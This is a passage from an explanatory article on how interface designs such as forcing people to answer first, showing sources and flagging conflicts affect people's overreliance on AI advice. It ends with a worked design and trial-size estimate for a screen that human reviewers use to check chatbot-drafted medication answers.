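The strongest evidence of unequal benefit comes from the full task, in which people also had to choose the best substitute. With wrong advice, correct choices rose from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking), but only from 3% to 6% among those low in it. Even that difference could be due to chance. The table also makes it harder to say who needs help, because the high group followed wrong advice more often, while the low group more often made some other mistake.

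The results on warnings are exploratory too. Zhou and colleagues tested at least ten combinations of trait and outcome, and only the link between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. They also measured AI literacy with only two questions.

Studies of this size are poorly suited to the question. Detecting a difference in a design's effect between two halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting its average effect if the difference is as large as that average, and about 16 times as many if it is half as large. It is therefore uncertain whether forcing and warnings widen the gap between people, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

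The pattern is clearer for links, since people who didn't open them can't have learned what the pages contained. Designers could reduce the effort of checking, for example by putting the relevant passage next to the answer. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence when it was part of the page.

The interface could also demand more thought from the people who need it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people low in need for cognition. Unlike people high in need for cognition, they did not trust or like the system less when it forced them to think. Communications of the ACM reports that Buçinca's group has since built a system that asks questions to gauge how much someone relies on the AI, then intervenes more if necessary.

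### A review screen for medication questions

Suppose a health helpline uses a chatbot to draft answers about medicines. Reviewers who are not pharmacists approve each draft before the helpline sends it. A caller asks for the usual starting dose of labetalol, and the draft gives 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

The screen first shows only the question and a passage from an approved leaflet. The reviewer types a dose or marks "can't tell", and only then sees the AI's draft answer beside the passage. The draft comes without an explanation or a confidence score. Software highlights any figure that conflicts with the leaflet. The reviewer then approves the draft, rejects it or refers it to a pharmacist.

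The times for the first and third elements in this table are assumptions.

| Element | Evidence | Extra time per draft | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the draft | Buçinca and colleagues: forcing cut following of wrong advice from 64% to 48% | 20 seconds | Reviewers reject more right drafts and d' does not rise, or they nearly always mark "can't tell" |
| Leaflet passage, no explanation | Kim and colleagues: people accepted 68% of wrong answers with sources alone and 77% with an explanation as well, but also fewer right ones (73% and 80%) | 11 to 30 seconds | Reviewers approve drafts that the passage contradicts, or reject more that it supports |
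| Highlighted conflicts | Kim and colleagues: people accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% with consistent ones | 5 seconds | Reviewers approve more wrong drafts that have no highlights, or reject right ones because of false alarms |
| No confidence score | Warren and colleagues: random signs of confidence changed ratings of right and wrong answers alike | None | A trial with scores produces a higher d' |
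| Referral to a pharmacist | Marcoccia and colleagues: access to AI made people much less willing to say "I don't know" | 5 minutes of a pharmacist's time per referral | Reviewers refer mostly right drafts, or almost none |

Nobody has tested these elements together, and they could interfere with each other. For instance, reviewers who come to depend on the highlights may stop reading the leaflet. The leaflet passage must also come from the helpline's own collection, because a chatbot that chooses its own evidence could pick a passage that supports its mistake.

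Suppose reviewers using a plain screen accept 85% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones, while those using the new screen accept 82% and 45%. That would raise d' from 0.78 to 1.04. If 5% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the new screen catches seven or eight more errors but wrongly stops about 28 more right drafts. If it adds 45 seconds per draft, reviewing takes 12.5 more hours, or about 100 minutes per additional error caught, not counting the pharmacist's time. A helpline might accept the extra time and wrongly stopped drafts for questions about drug doses, but not for questions about its opening hours.

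The helpline should test the screen by randomly assigning reviewers to the old or new version and giving them drafts that experts have already checked. The trial would need about 170 wrong drafts per screen to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of wrong drafts accepted, and about 900 right drafts per screen to detect a fall from 85% to 80% in the share of right drafts accepted. Both figures treat every decision as independent, so a real trial would need more. A small trial could therefore show that reviewers accept fewer wrong drafts with the new screen but miss that they also accept fewer right ones.

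To find out who benefits, the helpline could give every reviewer a work sample before the trial, use the scores to split them into a stronger and a weaker half, and randomly assign the old or new screen within each half. It should compare weaker reviewers on the new screen with weaker reviewers on the old one, rather than with their own earlier scores, which bad luck may have lowered. If only the stronger half improves, the helpline could require the weaker half to mark the sentence in the leaflet that supports each draft before approving it, and test that change the same way.
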